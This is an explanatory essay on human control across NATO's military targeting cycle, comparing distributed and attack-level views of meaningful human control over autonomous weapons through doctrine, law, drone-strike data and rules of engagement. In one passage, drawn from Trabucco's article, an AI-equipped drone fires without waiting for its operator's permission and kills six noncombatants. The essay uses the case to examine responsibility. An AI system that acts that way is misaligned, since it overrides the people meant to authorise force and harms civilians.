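# Human control distributed across the military targeting cycle

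## Military targeting, autonomous weapons and the question of where control lies

Targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, how and why, then carry out the attack and assess the result. Most of it is staff work, such as meetings, lists and legal reviews. It has become part of an international debate over autonomous weapons, which can find and strike targets on their own once someone has switched them on. Most governments and commentators agree that people must keep control over the use of force, but they disagree about where in the targeting process that control lies, and so about what would count as losing it.

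### Targeting as a process

In news reports, "targeted" usually means "struck". Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, a study based on conversations with more than fifty military practitioners, traces this usage to a time when targeting meant destroying enemy troops and equipment on the battlefield. The modern process developed with air power from the First World War onwards. It now links political objectives to individual missions and covers far more than bombing. For NATO, a target may be a facility, a person, an organisation, a piece of equipment or something that exists only in a computer network, and the response may be a missile, a cyber operation or a psychological campaign. Calling something a target therefore does not authorise an attack on it, and staff must make a legal assessment before anyone acts against it.

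The standard Western description of the process is NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), which officers know as AJP-3.9. The current text is Edition B, version 1. It divides the work into six phases:

1. **Objectives and guidance.** The joint commander turns political direction into military objectives and instructions for choosing targets.
2. **Target development.** Intelligence staff study the adversary and propose targets, and a board checks them against the objectives and the law.
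3. **Capabilities analysis.** Specialists match targets with weapons or other means and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. **Commander's decision and assignment.** The joint commander approves a ranked list and assigns the targets to particular forces.
5. **Mission planning and execution.** Those forces plan in detail, locate and confirm the target, and attack.
6. **Assessment.** Staff judge what the attack achieved and what it harmed, and recommend whether to strike again.

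Staffs don't follow the phases strictly in numbered order. Ekelhof, who worked from the previous edition, found that phases overlap and run at the same time, and that work returns to earlier phases. Forces release weapons only in the fifth phase. That phase has its own shorter cycle (find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess), and most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns the few steps around "engage".

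The same work takes place at three levels of command. At the strategic level, the North Atlantic Council, made up of the member states' representatives, sets the political aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military supplies. It also approves the rules of engagement, the orders on when, where, against whom and on whose authority soldiers may use force. NATO's senior military commander in Europe turns this direction into a strategic plan. At the operational level, the commander of the joint task force runs the campaign and approves the list of individual targets. At the tactical level, air, land, maritime and special operations commands plan the missions and fire the weapons. A pilot who drops a bomb therefore acts on choices that people at several headquarters have already made, some based on months of analysis.

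How thoroughly staff can work through the cycle for a target depends on time. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to take through the full cycle, such as a fixed radar station that aircraft will strike at a set hour. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that staff identify or locate too late for that, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter in the middle of the day. Staff follow the same steps but compress them, usually into the current 24-hour period of operations. An attack can also combine the two. For what NATO calls an on-call target, planners prepare the strike deliberately, then wait until someone finds the target before launching it.

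The targeting cycle's procedures do not apply to close combat, and they do not limit self-defence. Ekelhof therefore leaves defensive systems out of the analysis, since a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile without any elaborate targeting process. This exclusion is awkward because such guns are among the clearest examples of autonomous weapons now in service. An account of control based on the targeting cycle fits planned attacks best.

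### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, describes how this happens in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors measure heat, shape, speed, sound or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, which is the set of sensed characteristics that causes it to treat an object as a target. The user knows what type of object should trigger a strike, but does not choose the particular object or the exact time and place.

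Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. A landmine is a rudimentary example. Others are the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and almost always with an operator who watches and can intervene. Mines are the main exception to these practices. The ICRC also says the practices are becoming less strict as militaries invest in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets.

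Selecting and engaging targets are the *critical functions*, and they have dominated the discussion. The ICRC does not count a drone as an autonomous weapon if it flies itself to a waiting point but fires only on a pilot's command, because none of its autonomy is in a critical function. It also excludes decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend targets or actions to people who formally decide. Whether software counts as decision support or as part of an autonomous weapon depends little on how sophisticated it is. A program that marks suspected tanks on an analyst's screen supports a decision, but the same program performs a critical function if it is installed in a munition and its output triggers the warhead.

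The word "select" is also ambiguous. It can refer to officers putting a target, such as a bridge, on a list in phase two, or to a weapon's sensors finding a match. Ekelhof emphasizes the first sense and argues that the real selection of targets takes place largely before launch.

### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places three duties on people who attack. These duties recur throughout the targeting cycle, and the dispute about control is largely about who can fulfil them and when.

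*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and not to direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a military objective only while it is used that way, so an attack on it may be lawful in the morning and unlawful by evening. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions presumes that an object normally used by civilians is civilian if there is doubt. The United States rejects that presumption and recorded its position in a reservation to the NATO doctrine.

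*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An enemy lookout on the roof of a crowded apartment block is a lawful target, but the law forbids bombing the building to kill him if its collapse would kill dozens of residents for a small military gain. If the top floor housed the headquarters of an offensive, the comparison would be much harder, and no formula would settle it. NATO staffs prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm an attack may do to civilians and civilian objects, but under NATO doctrine the estimate is an aid, and the commander makes the judgement.

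*Precautions in attack* are duties on the people who plan an attack or decide to launch it. They must take every feasible step to check that the target is a lawful one, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. For example, an aircrew on its way to destroy a bridge may see a line of buses drive onto it. If the crew now expects excessive civilian harm, it must hold off, even if a commander approved the strike that morning.

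All three duties are hard to meet with an autonomous weapon for the same reason: judging the truck, the roof or the buses requires knowing the particular object and the moment of the strike, and the user knows neither when activating the weapon. The ICRC concludes that users must assess beforehand every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and period of its operation, and that they can do this only under strict limits on targets, area and time. Lawyers disagree about how close to the time of the strike someone must still be taking precautions.

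### Meaningful human control over what?

Article 36, a small British organisation and founding member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, coined the phrase that came to stand for this debate, "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The organisation shares its name with the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons. It set out its reasoning in a 2016 paper for government experts in Geneva. The first premise is that a machine applying force with no human control at all is broadly unacceptable. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without any real awareness of the situation, does not exercise control in a substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary and must be substantive, but the word "meaningful" does not specify how much control is enough.

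The vagueness was deliberate, because Article 36 wanted to start a negotiation. It remarked that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" in place of "meaningful" would have left governments with the same work to do. In a companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) began their list of matters still to negotiate with "Meaningful human control over what?" The original wording specified control over individual attacks, but others who took up the phrase often dropped that detail. The ICRC (2021) summarised expert opinion and found broad agreement on human control "over weapon systems and the use of force", which are two different things, and less clarity about the type and degree of control. Ekelhof lists three things that could be controlled: the weapon itself, its critical functions, or each attack.

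The choice affects whether a crew counts as having control. Suppose a crew launches six loitering munitions, each of which will strike any radar of a certain military type that it finds inside a square twenty kilometres across during the next two hours. If control means control of the weapon, the crew may well have it, because engineers have tested the munitions and the crew understands how they behave and can call them back. If it means control of the critical functions, the crew has given it up, because the munitions select the radars. If it means control of each attack, the answer depends on what counts as one attack. The launch might be a single attack, which an officer weighed and approved, or it might be six, none of which anyone weighed individually. The ICRC acknowledges that views differ on this point, but holds that every selection and engagement of a specific person or object is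 an attack, and that the attack begins when a human activates the weapon.

### Two views of control

On the distributed view, people exercise control across the whole targeting cycle. By the time the six munitions leave their launchers, people have set the aim of the campaign, ruled whole categories of target in or out, studied how the enemy's air defences fit together, taken legal advice, estimated the danger to civilians and chosen a weapon with a known range and endurance. Assessing control only in the last seconds before impact would leave out the decisions that did most to shape the result. Software that filters intelligence may also weaken human control over targeting even if a person fires every shot, a risk that the distributed view takes in but a debate about weapons can miss. One can hold this view without welcoming autonomy. Ekelhof thinks that autonomous technologies might increase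 human control by giving people a better understanding of the battlefield, but that careless use could lead to an unacceptable loss of control.

On the attack-level view, people must exercise control over each individual attack, close to the time it happens. Article 36 bases this on the structure of the law, which places legal duties on human beings and applies them to an attack on a specific military objective in the circumstances of the moment. Approving a broad plan cannot fulfil those duties, since an operation that looks acceptable as a whole may contain individual strikes that are violations. The view also has a practical basis, because in any given environment, a larger area and a longer period of independent operation make it less likely that what the user knew at launch still holds when the weapon strikes. Article 36 does accept that one attack may involve several strikes on several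 objects without a person triggering each one, provided that the attack's limits in space and time stay tight enough for someone to judge it.

Both camps accept that early decisions matter. Roff and Moyes, who want control at the level of attacks, also want it built into design, training and accountability. The camps disagree about whether early decisions by many people can make up for the lack of a human judgement at the end. Suppose that at twenty to twelve the sixth munition finds a radar of the right type, which the enemy has just towed into a school yard. An officer approved the type of target, the square and the two-hour period, but nobody decided to strike a school yard. Whether people controlled that strike depends on what each decision in the cycle fixed, what it left to the weapon, and whether the decisions together determined enough of the outcome to count as control.

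## The argument that humans control force through the whole process

A defender of the distributed view would say that the school yard is the wrong place to start, because the person who fires a modern weapon often decides very little at the end. The argument behind that reply comes mostly from a small circle of Dutch lawyers and retired generals, who worked it out between 2015 and 2019. None of them sets it out in numbered steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

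1. The law of war is concerned with what an attack does: whether it strikes a lawful target and keeps civilian harm within limits. No rule says that the person or device closest to the target must make that judgement.
2. Many people make the choices that settle what an attack does (the aim, the target, the weapon, the acceptable risk to civilians), and they make most of them before anyone fires.
3. Even with ordinary crewed weapons, the operator often makes few of these choices, yet hardly anyone thinks that such weapons are out of human control.
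4. So human control over force lies in the process as a whole, and the operator is one part of it.
5. An autonomous weapon works inside limits that people set through the same process.
6. So anyone who wants to know whether people control an autonomous weapon must examine the whole process.

The conclusion is modest because it identifies where to look for control but not how much is enough. It often appears alongside a stronger claim, that people control a weapon whenever they launched it through a sound process. The stronger claim requires a further premise, that limits on target type, area and time can substitute for a decision about a particular target. The sources differ on how far they support this premise.

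### The point of no return

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, a chapter in a volume that NATO published for defence policymakers, argued that no rule requires a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians or weigh civilian deaths against military gain, and that a rifle can do neither. Roorda complained that critics kept asking whether a machine could do these things. People have to make sure that an attack's effects are lawful, and they can do this by using a weapon only where its abilities are good enough. A munition with a crude sensor might be acceptable on an empty stretch of sea but not in a harbour.

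Roorda then argued that the most important decision comes at the last moment when a human can still influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is when they pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can reprogram in flight, it is some time after launch. For a platform that searches an area for enemy tanks and fires when it identifies one, it is when someone launches the platform, before it releases any munition.

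The person who takes this "central decision" has to know the present situation, how the weapon will behave, how the situation may change before the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders demand. If this knowledge doesn't convince them that the effects will stay within the rules, they must delay the decision or not attack. As a result, a commander may restrict a sophisticated weapon more tightly than a simple one, because the sophisticated weapon's responses are harder to foresee.

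Two things in this account seem to me less secure than Roorda makes them.

Roorda calls the rules of war result-oriented, but the duty to take precautions also requires specific actions, such as verifying the target and cancelling the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. Someone who launches a weapon and can no longer stop it has given up part of that duty, even if the strike turns out well.

The argument's other weak spot involves Roorda's distinction between two kinds of approved target. Staff may have developed and validated a specific vehicle at a specific location, or they may have approved enemy vehicles of a certain type without examining any individual vehicle. When a vehicle of that type turns up, staff normally have to collect more information about it before anyone may attack. If a tank-hunting platform finds it, the platform's sensors collect that information instead. Roorda's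 solution is that whoever launches the platform must be satisfied beforehand about everything it may find, which requires a great deal of foresight.

### The Dutch "wider loop"

The idea got a name, the "wider loop", later in 2015, when two bodies that advise the Dutch government published joint advice on autonomous weapons. These were the AIV, which covers foreign policy and defence, and the CAVV, which covers international law. Their *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) separates a narrow loop, in which a weapon selects and engages a target, from the wider loop, which includes the whole targeting process from the setting of objectives onwards.

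The advisers called a weapon autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack after launch. One of their few existing examples was the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars. No human takes part in the Harpy's narrow loop, but in the wider loop people choose the type of target, the area and the duration, and decide to launch. The definitive decision to use force therefore comes earlier, when a commander decides to deploy the weapon. The advisers knew that Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, but they concluded that any evaluation of meaningful human control should cover the entire targeting process.

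The advisers thought human control required more than a place in the wider loop. People must make informed and conscious decisions, must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the attack lawful, and must have tested the weapon and trained its users. Control is stronger when a weapon has a narrow task, a short mission and a static environment, and weaker when a complex weapon travels for a long time through changing surroundings. It disappears if a weapon learns from experience and rewrites its own rules, so that nobody can predict its behaviour. The advisers thought technology might eventually eliminate much of human control in this way.

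The outer boundary is harder to defend, because a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons would rule out almost nothing that armed forces are likely to buy. The advisers reserved that label for weapons that would run the whole targeting process themselves, including the choice of military objective, and they doubted that any state would want one. The Dutch government nevertheless adopted this boundary. The green-left party GroenLinks objected, wanting at least a supervisor able to intervene, and Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) later called the Dutch approach overly permissive.

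These sources are less independent than they look. Roorda thanked Merel Ekelhof and the lawyer Terry Gill for comments on the chapter. Gill sat on the committee that wrote the Dutch advice, and Ekelhof attended the committee's meetings as an observer. The advice also cites Roorda for the phases of targeting. The three sources develop one line of thought, so their agreement should not count as three separate confirmations of it.

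### What Ekelhof went to see

Roorda worked mainly from doctrine and law. Ekelhof thought doctrine could not explain targeting without the experience of the people who do it, and so joined targeting courses, war games and conferences, and watched simulations and exercises. Ekelhof also interviewed or talked to at least fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, planners, commanders, legal advisers, weapon operators and weaponeers, the specialists who match weapons to targets. The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned the research. It led to two articles in 2018 and to *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. A doctoral thesis, *The Distributed Conduct of War*, followed in December 2019.

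Roorda and Ekelhof both see human control as distributed across the targeting process, but they disagree about whether there is a central decision. In Roorda's account there is one, which the rest of the process informs, and one person must be satisfied about the whole attack at the point of no return. The fieldwork led Ekelhof to doubt that there usually is such a decision. In the practice Ekelhof describes, several people make critical decisions at different times, and some of them approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. There may therefore be nobody who has to be satisfied about the whole attack.

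Ekelhof states most of the method's limits. The material is mostly Western and, on technology, mostly American. Ekelhof left out Chinese and Russian developments for lack of reliable sources. The analysis concentrates on deliberate targeting and excludes self-defence. Most interviewees are anonymous, and the Dutch defence ministry cleared the information for release.

Fieldwork of this kind is good evidence of how trained staff divide up their work, but weaker evidence of how well that division holds when staff are tired, under attack or working with little intelligence. We can also learn little from it about armed forces that have no target boards or legal advisers, which might buy the same autonomous weapon without having the process that is supposed to control it.

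### A pilot above the clouds

The clearest case for the distributed view involves no autonomous weapon. In *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 article for the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof follows the pilot of an F-16 fighter on an illustrative mission to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs. The pilot flies at night in heavy rain, with cloud covering most or all of the sky.

The pilot starts with a briefing and a target package. The package describes the compound and gives its coordinates, the points where the bombs should hit, the recommended number and type of bombs, the weather forecast and a collateral damage estimate. The estimate rates the risk to civilians as low, as long as the mission follows the measures planners prescribed. Intelligence staff have already checked the information behind the target, legal advisers have reviewed the target, and a commander has approved it.

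The pilot then works through the short cycle that governs the attack itself:

- **Find.** The pilot flies towards the area from which the bombs can reach the compound. Since the coordinates are known, this is mostly navigation.
- **Fix.** Crews normally use their sensors here to identify the target. In this weather the pilot typically does not confirm it by sight, and relies on the aircraft's systems and on the earlier checks at headquarters.
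- **Track.** A compound doesn't move, so there is little to do.
- **Target.** This step is meant for questions of law, civilian harm and danger to friendly troops. Staff at headquarters have dealt with them. The pilot loads the coordinates and the angle, course and speed of impact, perhaps before take-off. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again.
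- **Engage.** The bomb's computer suggests when to release. The pilot presses the switch, which aircrews call "pickling", and the bomb guides itself to the coordinates.
- **Assess.** The pilot can often report only that the bombs hit. Others have to find out what they did.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law. The pilot trusts the chain of command to have chosen a lawful target, the computer to have chosen a good moment, and the bomb to hit the right place. On one reading, this pilot is Article 36's button-presser, who acts on a computer's cue and has no real control. On another, the pilot has control because the briefing gave enough information to expect a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof mentions both readings but drops the question, arguing that it concerns the wrong person and that the better question is how the military organisation ensures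 control over the critical decisions.

This is a sound argument against relying entirely on the operator for human control. A routine mission with a crewed aircraft would violate a rule that every operator must see the target and personally judge whether the attack is lawful, and one realistic counterexample is enough to refute such a rule. The rule would also direct attention away from the intelligence staff and commanders, whose mistakes the pilot could not have noticed.

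But the example does not show that people control an autonomous weapon in the same way. People chose that particular compound, studied it, estimated the harm that bombing it would do, and approved the attack. The bombs could not select another target. An advocate of the attack-level view can therefore accept the example, since somebody other than the pilot judged this attack. With the six loitering munitions, headquarters approved a description of a target, and neither headquarters nor the crew picked the radar in the school yard. Considering the staff as well as the operator helps the argument only if the staff made the judgement that the operator did not make.

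The bad weather makes the two cases more alike than supporters of the attack-level view might like. If a family took shelter in the compound that evening, the pilot would probably not see them, and neither would the user of a loitering munition. Still, staff can watch one known compound until shortly before the strike and call the pilot back if something changes. They can't do that for every place in a square twenty kilometres across where a radar might appear. One could also conclude from the example that dropping bombs blind deserves more scrutiny than it gets. Armed forces do this routinely, which shows what they accept as control but not whether it is enough.

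Ekelhof chose a fixed target with a low risk to civilians, and says that a pilot's role in legal compliance may be very different in dynamic targeting. In such cases, the briefing may come over the radio and contain only what the pilot needs for an effective attack. Some pilots may not know what type of target they are striking.

### Evidence from drone strikes

The F-16 mission illustrates who makes the decisions. For evidence about results, Ekelhof turned to work on American drones by Larry Lewis at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation in Virginia. The original study is CNA's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* (2014), and Marine Corps University's *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* is a book version that Lewis wrote with Vavrichek in 2016. Lewis and Vavrichek argue that defenders of drones confused the precision of a platform with the quality of a process when they claimed that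 a precise weapon on an aircraft that can watch for hours would by itself keep civilian casualties down.

Lewis and Vavrichek's main evidence comes from Afghanistan, where drone strikes were more likely to cause civilian casualties than several other forms of attack, including strikes by crewed aircraft. CNA reports that drone strikes were ten times as likely to do so as strikes by crewed aircraft in 2010 and 2011. This figure should be treated with caution because, as Just Security points out, it rests on a classified study of which only the executive summary is public. Lewis and Vavrichek conclude that civilian harm depends on the entire engagement process, in which they include training, mission planning, intelligence, the rules for using force, the assessment of damage, and whether commanders learn from earlier mistakes. In Iraq, for example, General Peter Chiarelli had American troops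 study the main causes of past incidents in which they used force against civilians, and casualties fell significantly.

Ekelhof describes the research as drawing on operational data from Pakistan and Afghanistan. The comparison between platforms uses Afghan data. For Pakistan, Marine Corps University's edition relies on public counts by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the New America Foundation, the second of which treats people of unknown status as civilians. In these counts, about two-thirds of the strikes before 2008 killed civilians, compared with about a third in 2008 and 2009 and about one in seven from 2010 onwards. Drones carried out all of these strikes, so the choice of drones over other aircraft cannot explain the fall. Changes in the process might explain it, but so might changes in the missiles or in the people the United States was trying to kill.

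These figures support the distributed view in one way. Human crews operated the drones and fired the missiles, but their presence at the end of the process did not prevent a high rate of civilian harm. This is a difficulty for the view that a person on the trigger is sufficient.

The last judgement before an attack still matters. In Afghanistan, most incidents that harmed civilians began when someone mistook civilians for the enemy. Soldiers thought people digging drainage ditches were planting bombs, or mistook farming tools for weapons. Better training and planning can make such mistakes rarer, but each one is a misjudgement about particular people at a particular moment. Harm is also a poor measure of control, because a commander with complete control of an attack may accept many civilian deaths, while a badly controlled weapon may hurt nobody because it happened to fly over empty ground.

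### How the process can lose control

Ekelhof describes people and technologies as forming a long chain, in which a decision at one link almost certainly affects or limits the decisions at others, and does not claim that people control the outcome of a process simply because they take part in it. Suppose an analyst in the F-16 mission mistakes a school for a barracks, and nobody catches the error. The legal adviser then reviews an attack on a barracks, the collateral damage estimate is based on a barracks, and the pilot flies above the clouds to a set of coordinates. Everyone after the analyst may work carefully and still have no control over what kind of building they attack. The first mistake could equally come from software that filters the analyst's data.

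Too little time or staff can also weaken the process. NATO members overestimated their targeting capacity in the Balkans in the late 1990s and again in Libya in 2011. Ekelhof writes that forces in such a campaign can easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, after which they mainly react to whatever appears. The phases still formally exist, but each target no longer has months of study behind it. Ekelhof also warns that governments may abandon their self-imposed limits on autonomy in a major war if they believe their enemies are taking greater risks.

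Ekelhof still sees a use for meaningful human control. The concept could mark the threshold between acceptable and unacceptable practice, as long as people apply it to the whole distribution of decisions and not only to the operator. Ekelhof gives no rule for how much human judgement must remain at each stage, or for which decisions a weapon may take over. Someone could accept the entire description of targeting and still insist that a human must judge the particular target at one of those stages.

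### Designers and campaign planners

If people who never touch the weapon can exercise control over it, there is no obvious reason to limit that control to headquarters staff. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar at the US Naval War College, extends the argument to the weapon's whole life cycle in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The article opens with an imagined strike. A drone equipped with artificial intelligence finds enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. It sends a request for permission to fire. The operator is still deliberating when the drone, with one second of good conditions left, fires and kills six noncombatants.

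Trabucco thinks that asking only whether the operator had control would miss most of what happened. Developers had defined how the system could behave, and a campaign planner had brought it into the area and authorised it to strike in remote places. The example is a good one because it depends on what the drone does when nobody replies. Either somebody chose that behaviour long before the vehicle appeared, or it was a fault that testing failed to find, so the operator's slowness does not fully explain the deaths.

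Trabucco divides the life cycle into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. Here too, earlier choices affect later ones. An operator may respond differently depending on whether the designer made the screen emphasise a 95 per cent chance that a target is hostile or a 5 per cent chance that it is not. A planner can send the weapon to the open sea or a desert, where few civilians are at risk, rather than to a city. Supervision at the end may add less than it seems to, since operators can struggle to keep up with a fast system and lose concentration with a slow one.

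A contributor to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control, shares this wider perspective with the concept's critics. The contributor treats control as a set of structures that people build to manage war, not as physical control of a weapon.

But each earlier stage adds a decision made with less knowledge of the eventual strike. The developer can decide how the drone responds to silence, but doesn't know which road it will watch. The planner knows the region and the campaign, but not who will be in the vehicle. Trabucco asks whether developers' choices could amount to meaningful human control, and leaves the question open. The article also expressly declines to say that the three stages together amount to such control.

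## Political guidance, rules of engagement and delegated authority

The people who decide whether to use force at all know the least about any particular strike, but only they can put a whole category of target off limits for everyone below them. Their decisions reach a weapon's crew mainly as orders about when the crew may use force and whom it has to ask first.

### From a mandate to a task

In NATO, political guidance begins before the first phase of the targeting cycle. The North Atlantic Council issues an initiating directive once it decides that military action is necessary. According to Ekelhof, the Council then sends the alliance's senior military committee its aims, approved target sets, desired end state and any limits it wants to impose.

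After turning this guidance into objectives, the joint commander consults repeatedly with the air, land and maritime commands to break them into tasks. Suppose the Council approves an operation to fly relief supplies into a besieged city, with air defences as an approved target set. The joint commander's objective might be to keep one air corridor safe, and the land command's task might be to suppress mobile radars near the corridor while the aircraft pass. If the land command uses the six loitering munitions for this, an officer should be able to trace any strike on a radar back to the objective of protecting the corridor, and from there to the Council's decision.

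Ekelhof concludes that people control the selection of targets from the top down even before the cycle starts. This is true of categories of targets, since the land command cannot add power stations if the Council leaves them out of the approved sets. But approving air defences as a category does not determine which radars to strike or when.

### What rules of engagement add

Rules of engagement fill part of this gap. In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, calls them the classic tool for controlling the use of force. NATO's definition also covers actions short of force that others might find provocative. American forces start from standing rules, which commanders adapt to the mission, place and threat, as Military.com explains in *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What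 ROE Actually Do* (2026).

Rules of engagement must stay within the law, but they are often stricter. Boddens Hosang gives the example of a tactical directive, a related kind of order, that forbids long-range artillery fire unless the supported unit can see the target. The law doesn't require this if the gunners have taken proper precautions, but a government may want it for political reasons. According to the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024), restrictive peacetime rules have also carried over into wartime operations. A government can lawfully drop such limits.

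Drafters of rules of engagement usually work from existing material. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *Sanremo handbook on Rules of Engagement* (2009), a public guide, offers sample rules, some with blanks marked "(SPECIFY)" for the drafter to complete. Most soldiers never read the finished rules. They carry a card with a simplified version, while combat pilots usually get a summary with their mission instructions.

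### Who may approve an attack

A rule that permits an attack does not specify who may approve it. Under NATO doctrine, the North Atlantic Council provides the authority, and commanders delegate control "as low as is reasonably possible". The level depends on the target and the expected harm. In the United States, the broadcaster Alhurra reports, approval moves up the chain of command if estimated civilian casualties exceed a threshold set by the president or the defence secretary. The political significance of an attack also affects who decides. Boddens Hosang points out that a "tactical" nuclear weapon is named for its yield and area of effect, but the decision to use one would certainly be made at the strategic level.

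CBS News, in *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), drew on a leaked study to describe how American drone strikes in Yemen and Somalia were approved in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree, and a single refusal stopped the operation. Two independent kinds of intelligence had to confirm that the person belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and no intelligence could contradict this. Strikes to defend forces in imminent danger did not require this process, and the regional command typically authorised them itself.

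Superiors can take back authority they have delegated. Israel National News reported in June 2026 that air strikes once approved in the field now needed approval from the chief of staff or even politicians (*America presses Israel to tighten rules of engagement in Lebanon*). Senior officers described a similar change in Gaza, although troops there could still act against immediate threats (Ben Kimon, 2026, *'Even armed terrorists require approval before troops engage'*).

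In a coalition, governments also attach national caveats, which limit what their own forces may do. A national commander can show a "red card" to refuse to take part in a strike that would breach national rules. NATO removed references to the "Red Card Holder" from its targeting doctrine in 2021, but the doctrine still makes targeting subject to the national laws of the countries that contribute troops.

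A red card is useful only if its holder has time to look at the target, the intelligence and the legal basis. In *The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Burak Oktenli (2026) argues that AI-accelerated targeting could remove that time. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 campaign against Iran. At that pace, one officer checking every target would have under a minute and a half for each, unless the targets had been checked beforehand.

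The loitering munitions attack the radars they find without further human approval, so anyone with a right to refuse must use it before launch. This resembles what Oktenli calls pre-delegated authority, where a commander on the spot receives discretion in advance to use force within set rules. Unlike the munition, however, a commander who sees a school can still decide not to use force.

### Rules for a loitering munition

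Boddens Hosang thinks the classic system can handle autonomous weapons, but may eventually need some customising to move from rules addressed to operators towards rules for specific weapons. The invented rules below show what this could involve for the munitions over the relief corridor.

| Rule | What can become a machine setting | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attack only air-defence radars of type (SPECIFY). | The target profile | Whether the profile fits that type and nothing else |
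| 2. Attack only in area (SPECIFY), between hours (SPECIFY). | A map boundary and a clock | Whether the area and hours suit the task |
| 3. Do not attack within (SPECIFY) metres of a site on the no-strike list. | Exclusion zones on the map | Whether the list is complete and current |
| 4. The brigade commander may approve a launch if expected civilian harm is low. Refer other cases to the joint commander. | A lock that opens only with the right officer's code | How much harm to expect |
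| 5. Attack a radar of another type only if its crew shows hostile intent. | At most, a measurable sign of intent | What the crew is about to do |
| 6. Do not attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive. | At most, a cap on the number of people detected nearby | Whether the military gain justifies the harm |

Rule 2 is the easiest to convert because a machine can measure position and time. Rule 3 would protect the school yard if the school were on the list, but it would not protect a school that had opened in a disused warehouse the month before and was not yet listed.

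Hostile intent, in rule 5, means that someone is about to attack. An engineer could replace it with something a sensor can detect, such as a radar that stops searching the sky and starts to track a single aircraft. But a crew may also track an aircraft to warn it off or identify it, so a munition that relied on this signal would follow a looser rule than the one the commander signed.

Rule 6 is even harder because the answer can change when nothing near the radar has changed. If the last relief aircraft landed at 11:30, a radar the munition finds at 11:40 matters less than it did, and civilian harm that was acceptable earlier may now be excessive. A data link could send the munition an update that the aircraft had landed, but someone would still have to decide how much civilian harm the remaining military advantage could justify.

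A real set of rules might not contain rule 6. Boddens Hosang notes that the text normally leaves out necessity and proportionality because everyone understands that they apply to all use of force. Soldiers learn this in training, but an engineer who faithfully converted the written rules into settings would leave out both principles.

The Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) argues, much as Roorda did, that people can confine autonomous weapons to situations where their use is lawful. Machine settings can do this where rules 5 and 6 hardly matter, but elsewhere they cover only part of what the rules require of a soldier.

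Rules of engagement can also govern the people who operate or supervise a system. Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, in *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggests that they could specify the form of supervision, the events a system must flag, and when an operator must consult a superior or a lawyer. Rules of engagement usually come with a letter of authority that states which limits each level of command may change. For instance, a brigade commander might be allowed to shrink the munitions' search area but need the joint commander's consent to enlarge it.

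In November 2024 a group of lawyers, officers and engineers in The Hague used a fictional case to test whether traditional numbered rules could carry such instructions. The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports their conclusion that rules of engagement remain the foundation but that AI may need its own directives, written for the particular context. That goes somewhat further than Boddens Hosang's customising.

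A rule that requires supervision may achieve less than its drafters hope. Boddens Hosang distinguishes oversight from control, noting that the operator of an automatic defensive gun can shut it down to prevent further firing but cannot intervene once it has fired.

### Vague guidance and secret rules

All these rules depend on guidance from the top, which Ekelhof describes as often "very broad and vague". If the objective is a safe air corridor, an officer can trace a strike on a radar to that objective and check whether the strike helped. But an officer could connect almost any target to an objective such as weakening the enemy's will to fight, so tracing strikes to it would not limit the choice of targets.

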